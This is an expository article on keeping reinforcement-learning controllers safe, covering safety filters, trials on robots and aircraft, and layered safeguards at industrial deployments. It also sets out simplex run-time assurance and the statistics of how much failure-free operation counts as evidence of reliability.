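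In simulation, more computation improved the filter's plans but made the robot less safe. When one version of the filter went from three rounds of calculation to six, the average number of planning steps with a predicted violation fell from 9.1 to 6.5, but the number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8. Planning time had increased from about 260 to 640 milliseconds, so the robot had already moved by the time the plan was ready. Most contacts occurred while a leg was swinging or when the policy took an extra step, so a safe target for the foot did not ensure a safe path to it.

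The physical robot crossed cluttered floors and walked around larger obstacles, and Shirwatkar and colleagues report that it completed all runs successfully. In simulation, the robot could touch objects and keep walking, so the completed runs do not show that the physical robot avoided contact. The filter also requires every obstacle's shape and position in advance, and the researchers state that the method has no theoretical safety guarantee.

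*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a projection filter with a hard safety guarantee. The filter uses forward reachability analysis and allows for bounded disturbances and measurement errors. The team ran it on an F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, to demonstrate that it is fast and robust enough for a real system.

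The team used shortcuts to look two seconds ahead in real time. The car moves the same way regardless of its position or heading, so they could calculate the reachable positions in advance and shift or rotate them to fit. Five precomputed sets were enough. The filter also solved a simplified version of the projection problem, which is faster but rejects some safe commands.

Krasowski, whose dissertation includes this work, says its hardware tests validate real-time capability. But a filter can meet every deadline even if its disturbance bound is too narrow, so the bound needs a separate test.

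### Designing a trial that can fail

Some of the most informative physical trials used policies trained by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a Franka robot arm put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path, and ran each setting 20 times. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in no runs with a barrier filter.

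The team also counted how often the arm finished its task. With one of the two policies tested, the filter reduced success on the sponge task from 30% of runs to 5%, because it pushed the arm into positions the demonstrations had not covered. Training on demonstrations with more varied routes raised the success rate with the filter to between 65% and 75%. Without the filter, the policies trained on these demonstrations still hit the obstacle in 20% to 35% of runs.

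The experiment was well designed because the obstacle forced the filter to act in every run, and counting safety and success separately revealed a drawback that neither count would have shown alone. Still, 20 runs without a collision cannot rule out occasional ones. The barrier also represented only the gripper and the obstacle, so it would not have prevented the arm's elbow from hitting something.

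To test a guarantee this way, an engineer should record at least the following in every control cycle:

- the size and duration of any violation, measured by an instrument that the filter does not use, such as motion capture
- the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed
- any step at which the filter found no safe action or finished late, and what the backup controller then did
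- the spare margin, such as the distance left after a full stop
- the difference between the predicted and real motion, as a share of the disturbance bound

The last entry makes it possible to interpret the others. A robot can stay safe because the guarantee worked, or because nothing challenged it.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded assumptions held | Supports the guarantee, if the filter had to act | The proof, program or specification is wrong, or an unrecorded assumption failed |
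| An assumption failed | The robot was safe, but the guarantee did not apply | The bound was too narrow, or the conditions were outside those permitted |

The H1 results would be more useful with such a record. They show 0.80 speed violations per second, but not how far each joint exceeded its limit. If the team had established a bound on $\delta$ beforehand, it could have checked whether every overshoot stayed within $\delta/\lambda$, as the theory predicts.

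The trial should also test the machine under the worst conditions the proof covers. A filter's proof holds for any policy, so the tester can use a deliberately bad one. For the cart, this could be a program that always commands full acceleration towards a foam block. The tester would add the heaviest permitted load, wet the floor and adjust the brakes to the weakest level the filter assumes.

A tester can judge whether a trial was hard enough from the distance left unused when the cart stops. If we ignore sensor error and delay, a filter designed for braking at 3 m/s² reserves 0.67 m for a stop from 2 m/s. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the cart stops in 0.50 m and leaves 0.17 m unused. A trial in which the smallest margin is 0.17 m has not tested the assumed worst case, even if it is repeated many times.

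A few trials should go beyond the limit, where the proof no longer applies, to show how badly the machine fails. If the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the same cart hits the foam at about 0.8 m/s. The hard pushes that Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated humanoid served this purpose. An operator can use such results to decide whether people may be nearby.

Finally, the trial should compare the provably safe system with one that a competent engineer would deploy without a proof, such as a policy with a carefully chosen training penalty, clipped motor commands and a simple stopping rule. A policy with no protection is too easy to beat. Both systems should get the same amount of tuning and the same starting positions, with the runs in random order so that wear and battery charge affect them equally. The tester should fix the number of runs and define a violation in advance.

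### What the tuned penalty implies

In the Caltech squatting task, PPO with a suitable penalty was about as safe as an algorithm designed around a safety theorem. This suggests that teams that rely on simulation and testing can reach similar violation rates without the extra mathematics. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the evidence that either policy was safe came from tests.

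Mestres and colleagues report that the right penalty weight depends heavily on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it in advance. On the drone task, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, although they think more careful tuning might have helped. Their own algorithm needed little tuning there, which is a practical advantage even without a valid guarantee.

Tuning also makes test results look better than they are. Suppose a team tries ten penalty weights, and all ten policies violate a limit in 1% of episodes. If the team tests each policy for 100 episodes, there is a 99% chance that at least one has no violations. The team would probably choose that policy and might report it as perfectly safe. It should choose the weight using one set of tests, then test the chosen policy again and report only the new result.

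Running new tests in simulation does not remove the simulator's errors. Without the filter, the H1's walking policy averaged 3.14 violations per second in simulation and 10.04 on the robot. Speed violations rose from zero in simulation to about one per second on the robot. A team without a proof therefore has to count violations on the physical robot, and count them again whenever it retrains the policy.

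The squatting comparison did not include a filter with a hard guarantee, so it does not show that a penalty can replace one. A fairer test would run both on the same robot, with disturbances at the filter's assumed bound and in situations that the penalty's designers had not seen.

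## How reinforcement learning already in service is kept safe

Reinforcement learning already runs part of a chemical plant, has cooled large buildings and has flown a fighter jet. The companies and agencies have described how they introduced these controllers and, in less detail, how they prevent harm. None reports a safety proof that covers the learned policy. They rely on limits on what the policy can control, protective equipment that was often already in place, and people who can switch the policy off.

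### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column at the plant separates butadiene, one of the raw materials, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Product quality suffers if the liquid level fluctuates, and too much steam wastes energy. The plant's ordinary control system could not manage the two valves involved, so operators adjusted them by hand.

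The automation company Yokogawa replaced this manual work with a policy trained by FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three steps:

1. The policy learned on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers refined it, and operators typed the valve settings it suggested into the control system.
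3. The companies "ensured safety" and let the policy control the valves directly.

In the second step, an operator could reject a bad setting before it reached a valve. A reviewer would want the most detail about the third step, but Yokogawa describes it in a single line.

Direct control began with a 35-day test from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the policy resumed control for most of the following year, and ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems in that time, even though the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. It also reports that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. These results come from the supplier and its customer.

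Plant staff told Yokogawa that they were not worried about safety because the plant has its own safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal control. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, a Yokogawa vice president says the company relied on existing interlocks, which shut equipment down when a measurement passes a limit. Yokogawa also checked the policy against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability.

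During the 35-day test, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Human takeover works only if people can recognise when it is needed, which is hard when good decisions look strange. The operators now feel comfortable with the AI, which could make them slower to step in if it goes wrong.

The public accounts do not include how often an operator or an interlock stopped the policy, or what limits apply to the valve positions. It is also unclear how long each version ran. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown, but according to the later account, a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the test. These may be different shutdowns, but an assessor would need to know whether they are.

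### Cooling and heating plants

Google's data centres are the best-known example of learned cooling control, but the most detailed public evidence comes from other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a system called BCOOLER on a university's cooling plant and on a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. They describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still does not count the data centres as a confirmed use, because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller uses reinforcement learning rather than ordinary predictive control.

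Every five minutes, BCOOLER chooses settings such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules about commands.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and the extreme values of 24 measurements over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER discards a combination if, for any of these measurements,

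$$\mu+\alpha\sigma>u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution.

3. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tries a promising but uncertain one.

The existing building controls then check the chosen settings and can change them. BCOOLER can guarantee that its commands obey a rule, such as a maximum temperature setting. It can't guarantee the resulting temperature, because it relies on a learned prediction of it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that BCOOLER broke the limits on measurements about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Some of those limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

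The old controller ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old controller automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. In three-month trials in which the two controllers alternated daily, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

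BCOOLER retrained every day on data from the building, so no one could test a fixed policy in advance. It learned, for example, that a sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, so it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still deliver water at the 45 °F limit. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have delivered water 2 °F above the limit until BCOOLER learned of the change. A fallback that does not depend on the policy's predictions is useful when equipment changes unexpectedly like this.

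*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy at a research factory in Darmstadt that chose every three minutes which heat sources to run and whether to charge or discharge a heat store. Local controllers continued to operate the pumps and valves, and the old rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in a storage tank left a permitted range, which was 45 to 85 °C during production. The policy ran stably but performed much worse than in simulation.

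This fallback acts only after the temperature has passed the limit, so the limit must be below the temperature at which damage starts. If the tank can warm by at most $r$ degrees a minute and the fallback needs $\tau$ minutes to take effect, the gap must be at least $r\tau$ degrees. With $r = 0.5$ °C a minute and $\tau = 6$ minutes, that is 3 °C.

Some operators have not yet let the learned policy control equipment. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates cooling-valve positions for 104 hotel units in *shadow mode*, logging its decisions without carrying them out. Once the system controls the valves, a fixed rule will let each one move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so closing a fully open valve will take most of an hour. The rule does not limit a valve's final position, so a bad policy could still shut off the cooling.

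Shadow mode can reveal absurd commands at no risk. But the building never carries them out, so Ali and colleagues say they cannot yet establish the effect on comfort or energy use. *LC-Opt* (2025) also plans a shadow stage for liquid cooling in data centres, after trials on a smaller physical system and before supervised control of non-critical equipment.

### AI agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controllers. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the US military's research agency, reports no major problems but some differences from simulation. The team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in less than a year, according to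 Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The programme led to the first dogfights between an AI-flown jet and a piloted one.

The agents in the first AI dogfights learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added such limits before the live flights. In the air, the agents flew defensively before they were allowed to attack. It is unclear how much of each agent was learned, because Shield AI, a supplier, says in *Autonomy for the World* only that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate".

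The aircraft's main automatic protection is a system of "safety trips" that, according to The Air Current, dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says that each of these flight tests was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

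The trips do not depend on which agent is flying, so engineers could change the agents freely. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trip system let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. A safety filter also lets engineers change the agent freely.

The safety pilot may have offered less protection than it seems. Kohler reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second, too little time for a pilot to notice a mistake, take over and turn away. Keeping the aircraft safely apart probably depended on planning and the agent's own behaviour. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the 200 limits concerned the distance to the other aircraft.

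The pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging. But the automatic system may still have tripped, and the accounts don't include a count of trips.

Flights have continued with more realistic tasks. In April 2026, agents used live infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 converted from the operational fleet. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control, and the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged. The announcement does not mention an automatic trip system like the X-62A's, so outsiders cannot tell how much the jet's safety depends on the pilot.

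### Walking robots

We know the least about the safeguards on commercial humanoids. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking policy for its Figure 02 robot. The company trained the policy on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, exposing them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. It then transferred the policy to real robots without further training, using a fast control loop to correct errors in motor torque. It shows ten robots walking with the same policy.

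The robotics company Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. Its account does not describe any speed limit, emergency stop, minimum distance from people or response to a fall. Figure may well have all of these, but a customer could not judge the robot's safety from this account.

A humanoid is also harder to stop safely than the AI at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, where an operator who knows the two valves well takes over. Cutting power to a humanoid in mid-stride makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Its backup controller has to keep it balanced or lower it to the ground, which may be almost as difficult as walking.

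### Layers of protection

Engineers call this approach layered protection because each safeguard is there in case another fails. The table lists the layers that the published accounts describe.

| System | What the policy controls | What can override it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Two valves | Interlocks and operators | Normal plant control |
| BCOOLER | Settings of a cooling plant | Command rules, building controls, automatic cut-off and staff | The old controller |
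| Darmstadt heating network | Choice of heat sources and storage mode | Temperature limits | The old controller |
| X-62A | The aircraft's manoeuvres | Safety trips and safety pilot | Automatic stabilisation, then the pilot |
| Figure 02 | Walking | Not described | Not described |

Safety layers help most when they fail independently. If an interlock at the distillation column reads the same level sensor as the policy, both fail when that sensor sticks. Public accounts of the ENEOS plant do not specify whether the two use separate sensors.

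A new controller can also make an existing safeguard less protective by triggering it more often. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If careful operators need it once a year, it will fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a learned policy needs it once a week, it will fail about once in 19 years, even though the interlock is unchanged. Operators should therefore count how often each safeguard acts before and after the policy takes over.

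### Run-time assurance and the simplex architecture

*Run-time assurance* means supervising a controller that nobody can fully verify. Its classic form is the *simplex architecture*, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. Engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation, much as the X-62A team does.

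The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, already in service, supervises human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if that path hits the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses it as an example of a backup that takes over through a switch.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Take the cart from the earlier sections, moving at 2 m/s, with brakes that deliver 4 m/s² and a motor that can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². A monitor that ignores the policy's proposed action must allow for full acceleration during the next 0.1 s. The cart would travel 0.21 m and reach 2.2 m/s, so the monitor has to start full braking when the obstacle is closer than

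$$0.21+\frac{2.2^2}{2\times 4}\approx 0.82\ \text{m}$$

A safety filter that checks the proposed action can intervene later than a simplex monitor. At 0.6 m, it would still allow the policy's action if it brakes at 1.9 m/s² or more. The simplex monitor is more cautious and intervenes more harshly, but it is simpler and does not need the policy's next action as an input.

The same induction proof can cover both designs, because a filter that replaces unsafe actions with those of a backup controller is a simplex system that decides afresh at every step. Both designs differ more from the fallbacks in most of the cases above than they do from each other. The proof requires that the backup work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. At Darmstadt, the system switches to the old controller when a measurement passes a limit, and the published description includes no proof that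 this controller can always recover from there. The designers rely on slow temperature changes and on their experience with the old controller.

But PS2-RL's learned backup shows that a backup does not have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks safely control groups of modelled F-16s even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. This approach could suit humanoid robots, for which a learned recovery policy may be the only workable backup. The robot would need a model good enough to check the recovery before each step, and enough time to run the check.

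Sudden switching can also interrupt a task or disturb a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this by blending the two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the spare safety margin and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the invariant set, $\lambda$ is 1 and only the backup acts, in this case a level 180-degree turn. To find $h$, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre and records how close the aircraft comes to a limit.

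The team flew this filter on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 tests over five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responds to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The team still reports a 100% success rate. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, so the proof does not strictly cover the real jet.

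In these flights, a filter with a formal proof ran on the same aircraft that the AI agents fly, but it supervised a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A.

### Whether slow plants need a proof

The heating and cooling cases suggest that a proof is unnecessary where the process is slow and the old safeguards work. The Darmstadt controller makes a decision every three minutes, during which the cart would travel 360 m. People and fallbacks have time to act, and overheating a room causes no lasting damage.

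A proof might also add little, because it would need an accurate model of the plant. The Darmstadt team calibrated its simulator with real data, but the simulated energy totals over two days still differed from the measured ones by 5% to 6%. Several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. An interlock can work without such a model, as long as it has a well-chosen limit, a working sensor and a reliable way to shut the equipment down.

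But errors in a slow process are not always easy to correct. ENEOS would like to use FKDPP in its polymerisation plant as well. Polymerisation releases heat, which speeds up the reaction, so a small error can grow quickly. Engineers would have to check again whether the interlocks act early enough. They would also have to consider combinations of valve movements that no operator would have tried, since the original designers may not have planned for them.

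Simple guarantees are still worth having in these plants. BCOOLER's command rules and the hotel's limit on valve speed hold whatever the policy proposes, take almost no effort to check, and need no model of the building. For a slow plant with a trusted fallback, such limits combined with tested interlocks seem a reasonable substitute for a proof about the whole process.

### What keeps learned controllers out of faster work

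Some researchers see the lack of guarantees as a barrier to more dangerous uses. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) says explicit guarantees are necessary for safety-critical systems and still need significant research. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning rarely reaches production in such settings and proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether to deploy a policy, use a conventional controller instead, or reject the policy.

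Learned controllers are uncommon even in slow plants, which can often manage without safety proofs, and this suggests that missing proofs are not the main obstacle. Lademann and colleagues note that most studies of industrial energy systems never leave simulation, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. A safety proof would not solve the problems they describe, which include the cost of building simulators, equipment that changes after training, and operators who distrust unfamiliar behaviour. Luo and colleagues also found that no standard algorithm worked without major changes, which a proof would not fix either.

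The X-62A also shows that a learned controller can fly a fast and dangerous machine without a safety proof, if there is a trusted way to take control back from it. Kohler writes that aviation had long ruled out machine learning because of high risk and "lack of independent control". On the X-62A, the safety trips and the pilots provided that control. A humanoid may likewise need a dependable backup more than a proof about its walking policy.

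The missing proof may matter more without a pilot on board. DARPA intends its F-16 flights to prepare for teams of uncrewed aircraft, where no one on board can take over after a safety trip. The automatic recovery must then succeed by itself from every state where it might start. The X-62A filter flights suggest that proving this for a fixed manoeuvre is realistic when the limits concern altitude and airspace. Singletary and colleagues leave the problem of avoiding other aircraft, the main danger in a dogfight, to future work.

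## How much failure-free operation counts as evidence

ENEOS's learned controller ran a distillation column for most of a year with no reported problems. That is encouraging, but a controller that fails occasionally can also run that long without failing, by luck. A clean record is stronger evidence the longer it is and the more closely past conditions match future ones.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a machine fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour, and that failures are independent. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Engineers commonly rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is then given by

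$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ per hour. At that confidence level, a year without failures rules out rates above about three failures a year. It does not rule out two a year, because about one plant in seven with that rate would still have no failures in its first year.

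Showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years for one machine, or 125 days for a thousand machines running around the clock. If one failure occurs during $n$ hours of testing, the upper bound on the hourly failure rate rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the test has to run for 4.7 million hours. For 99% confidence with no failures, the bound is $4.6/n$.

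The same rule works for separate trials, such as emergency stops. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the upper bound on $p$ is again about $3/n$.

The assumptions matter as much as the number of hours. A thousand robots tested for 125 days have not been through a full year of seasons, and none of their bearings has a year of wear. If they all work on the same dry floor, their three million hours provide no evidence about wet floors. The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure and don't change the machine during the test.

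### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Aircraft regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this is not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

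Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing such software would take. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

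Littlewood and Strigini express the limit in another way. If an observer starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after $t_0$ failure-free hours the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have expected close to that many before the test. A safety proof could provide part of the justification that this prior belief needs.

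For cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that an autonomous fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before sale by test driving alone.

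These results concern very low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Showing that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 trials without a failure.

Slow systems are also easier to test because they make fewer decisions. The Darmstadt heating controller decides every three minutes, so three million hours of operation contain 60 million decisions. If simulating each decision took 0.1 seconds, one computer could finish in 69 days. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for slow systems but add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than computing it. The simulator must also be accurate, and the one used in Darmstadt had noticeable errors.

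### What driverless fleets have accumulated

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015. Waymo, the successor to that project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries.

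The 270 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's comparison groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes. The 95% reduction is also based on few crashes. In March 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving over 4 million miles a week. That implies human drivers would have roughly one such crash per 4 million miles, or about 64 in 270 million miles. A 95% reduction leaves about three. Allowing for chance, the expected number over that distance could be as high as eight, still about 88% fewer than for human drivers.

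A clean record can be weak evidence of safety when the event is rare. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. According to Waymo, a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 over that distance, but drivers with that average would have had none about 30% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for injuries of any severity, which were common enough for the 86% reduction to be statistically significant.

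The main figures come from Waymo, with some outside scrutiny. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo reports crashes to federal authorities, but that analysts see limits in the data because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

This record does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because the cars drove most of the miles after they entered public service. Waymo describes its published data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to judge whether the system is ready for the road. A company launching its first hundred warehouse robots has no such record, so it needs other evidence.

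### What an update does to earlier evidence

The 3/n rule applies only to the version of the system that ran for the $n$ hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Retraining is a more drastic change than most fixes because it can alter a neural network's response to every input.

Suppose that a policy has three million clean hours, and its developers then retrain it. They are 99% sure that the new version is as good as the old one, but there is a 1% chance that it fails once every 1,000 hours. Taking the old rate as one failure per million hours, the expected rate for the new version is

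$$0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times10^{-3}\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

per hour, about eleven times as high. After 5,000 clean hours, a fault that severe would almost certainly have shown itself, and the expected rate is nearly back to the old figure. But if the possible new fault causes a failure only once every 100,000 hours, ruling it out equally well takes 500,000 hours. A short test after an update can therefore catch serious new faults but not rare ones.

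A large fleet can run these tests quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would need about three weeks without a serious crash to show that a new release has serious crashes no more often than human drivers do. The public would be exposed to the new release during those weeks.

Repeated testing and fixing also becomes less productive over time. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control program that had failed 40 times when its total testing time was 22 times its estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, total testing time was 70 times the estimated average. The faults that cause failures most often appear early, and the rest are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

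### Combining a proof with test results

A filter's proof holds for any policy, so the evidence for the filter can remain valid after the policy is retrained. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine confidence in a simple component with test results for a complex one. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The requirement was therefore that it fail at most once in 1,000 *demands*, occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The hard-wired backup system is simple enough that it may have no design faults.

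For a robot, a demand could be a person stepping into its path. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the policy alone would cause a collision on a randomly chosen demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the filter is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

$$\Pr(\text{collision on a demand})\le p_A\,p_B$$

A collision requires both the policy and the filter to fail, and a perfect filter never fails. To be cautious, the proof assumes that an imperfect filter fails every time the policy does. Whether the filter is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing it doesn't change the probability that the policy fails on a given demand. The probability of a collision on that demand is therefore at most the probability that the policy fails multiplied by the probability that the filter is imperfect.

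If the policy fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the filter or its assumptions are flawed, the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand. Testing the whole system to that level would take 300,000 demands without a failure, while testing the policy takes 3,000. Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs like this, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

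The 1% is the chance that the design has a flaw, not the fraction of demands on which the filter fails. Every robot with that design would have the same flaw. For a fleet that meets 100,000 demands a year, the bound allows an average of one collision a year. That average combines a 99% chance of no collisions from such a flaw with a 1% chance of up to 100. To prepare for the second case, an operator should be able to stop the whole fleet after the first collision.

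### When the bound applies

The policy's failure probability has to be measured without the filter. A policy trained with a filter may depend on it completely, as PS2-RL's quadrotor policy did. For such a policy, $p_A$ is close to 1, so the bound is no better than the 1% chance that the filter is flawed.

Littlewood and Rushby also distinguish a perfect filter from one with a valid proof. A proof can be valid for a specification that omits a hazard, so the 1% has to cover the specification and the code as well as the algebra. The 1% also has to refer to something that is true or false for the design as a whole. The assumption that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² of deceleration, for example, may hold on most demands but fail on a wet patch. Such an assumption has its own failure probability per demand, which must be added to the bound.

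Even the 1% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1% and 0.01% are credible for suitable software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the record of similar earlier systems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this kind of reasoning, a method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of failing next time, if the observer knew nothing beforehand. Reaching 1% would take 98 successful filters of the same kind. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems are also a reason for caution, although those systems were much larger than a braking filter.

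Testing the complete system can strengthen a justified belief considerably. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that causes a collision with some unknown probability $f$ per demand, and otherwise it has none. After $n$ clean demands, this possibility contributes about

$$0.01\,f\,e^{-fn}\le\frac{0.01}{e\,n}\approx\frac{0.0037}{n}$$

to the expected failure probability. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one adds little risk, so the worst case is $f=1/n$. After 3,000 clean demands, the expected probability is at most about 1.2 in a million. For an observer with no prior evidence, it would be about one in 3,000. The proof makes each test about 270 times as informative, provided the 99% confidence is justified.

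### Shared sensors and false alarms

If the policy and the filter use the same camera, neither can react to a person whom the camera misses. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such shared causes:

$$\Pr(\text{collision on a demand})\le C+p_A\,p_B$$

In the paper's example, $C$ is one in 100,000, which doubles the total to two in 100,000. If a robot's camera misses one person in 10,000, the total is 11 in 100,000, and even a perfect filter would lower it only to 10 in 100,000.

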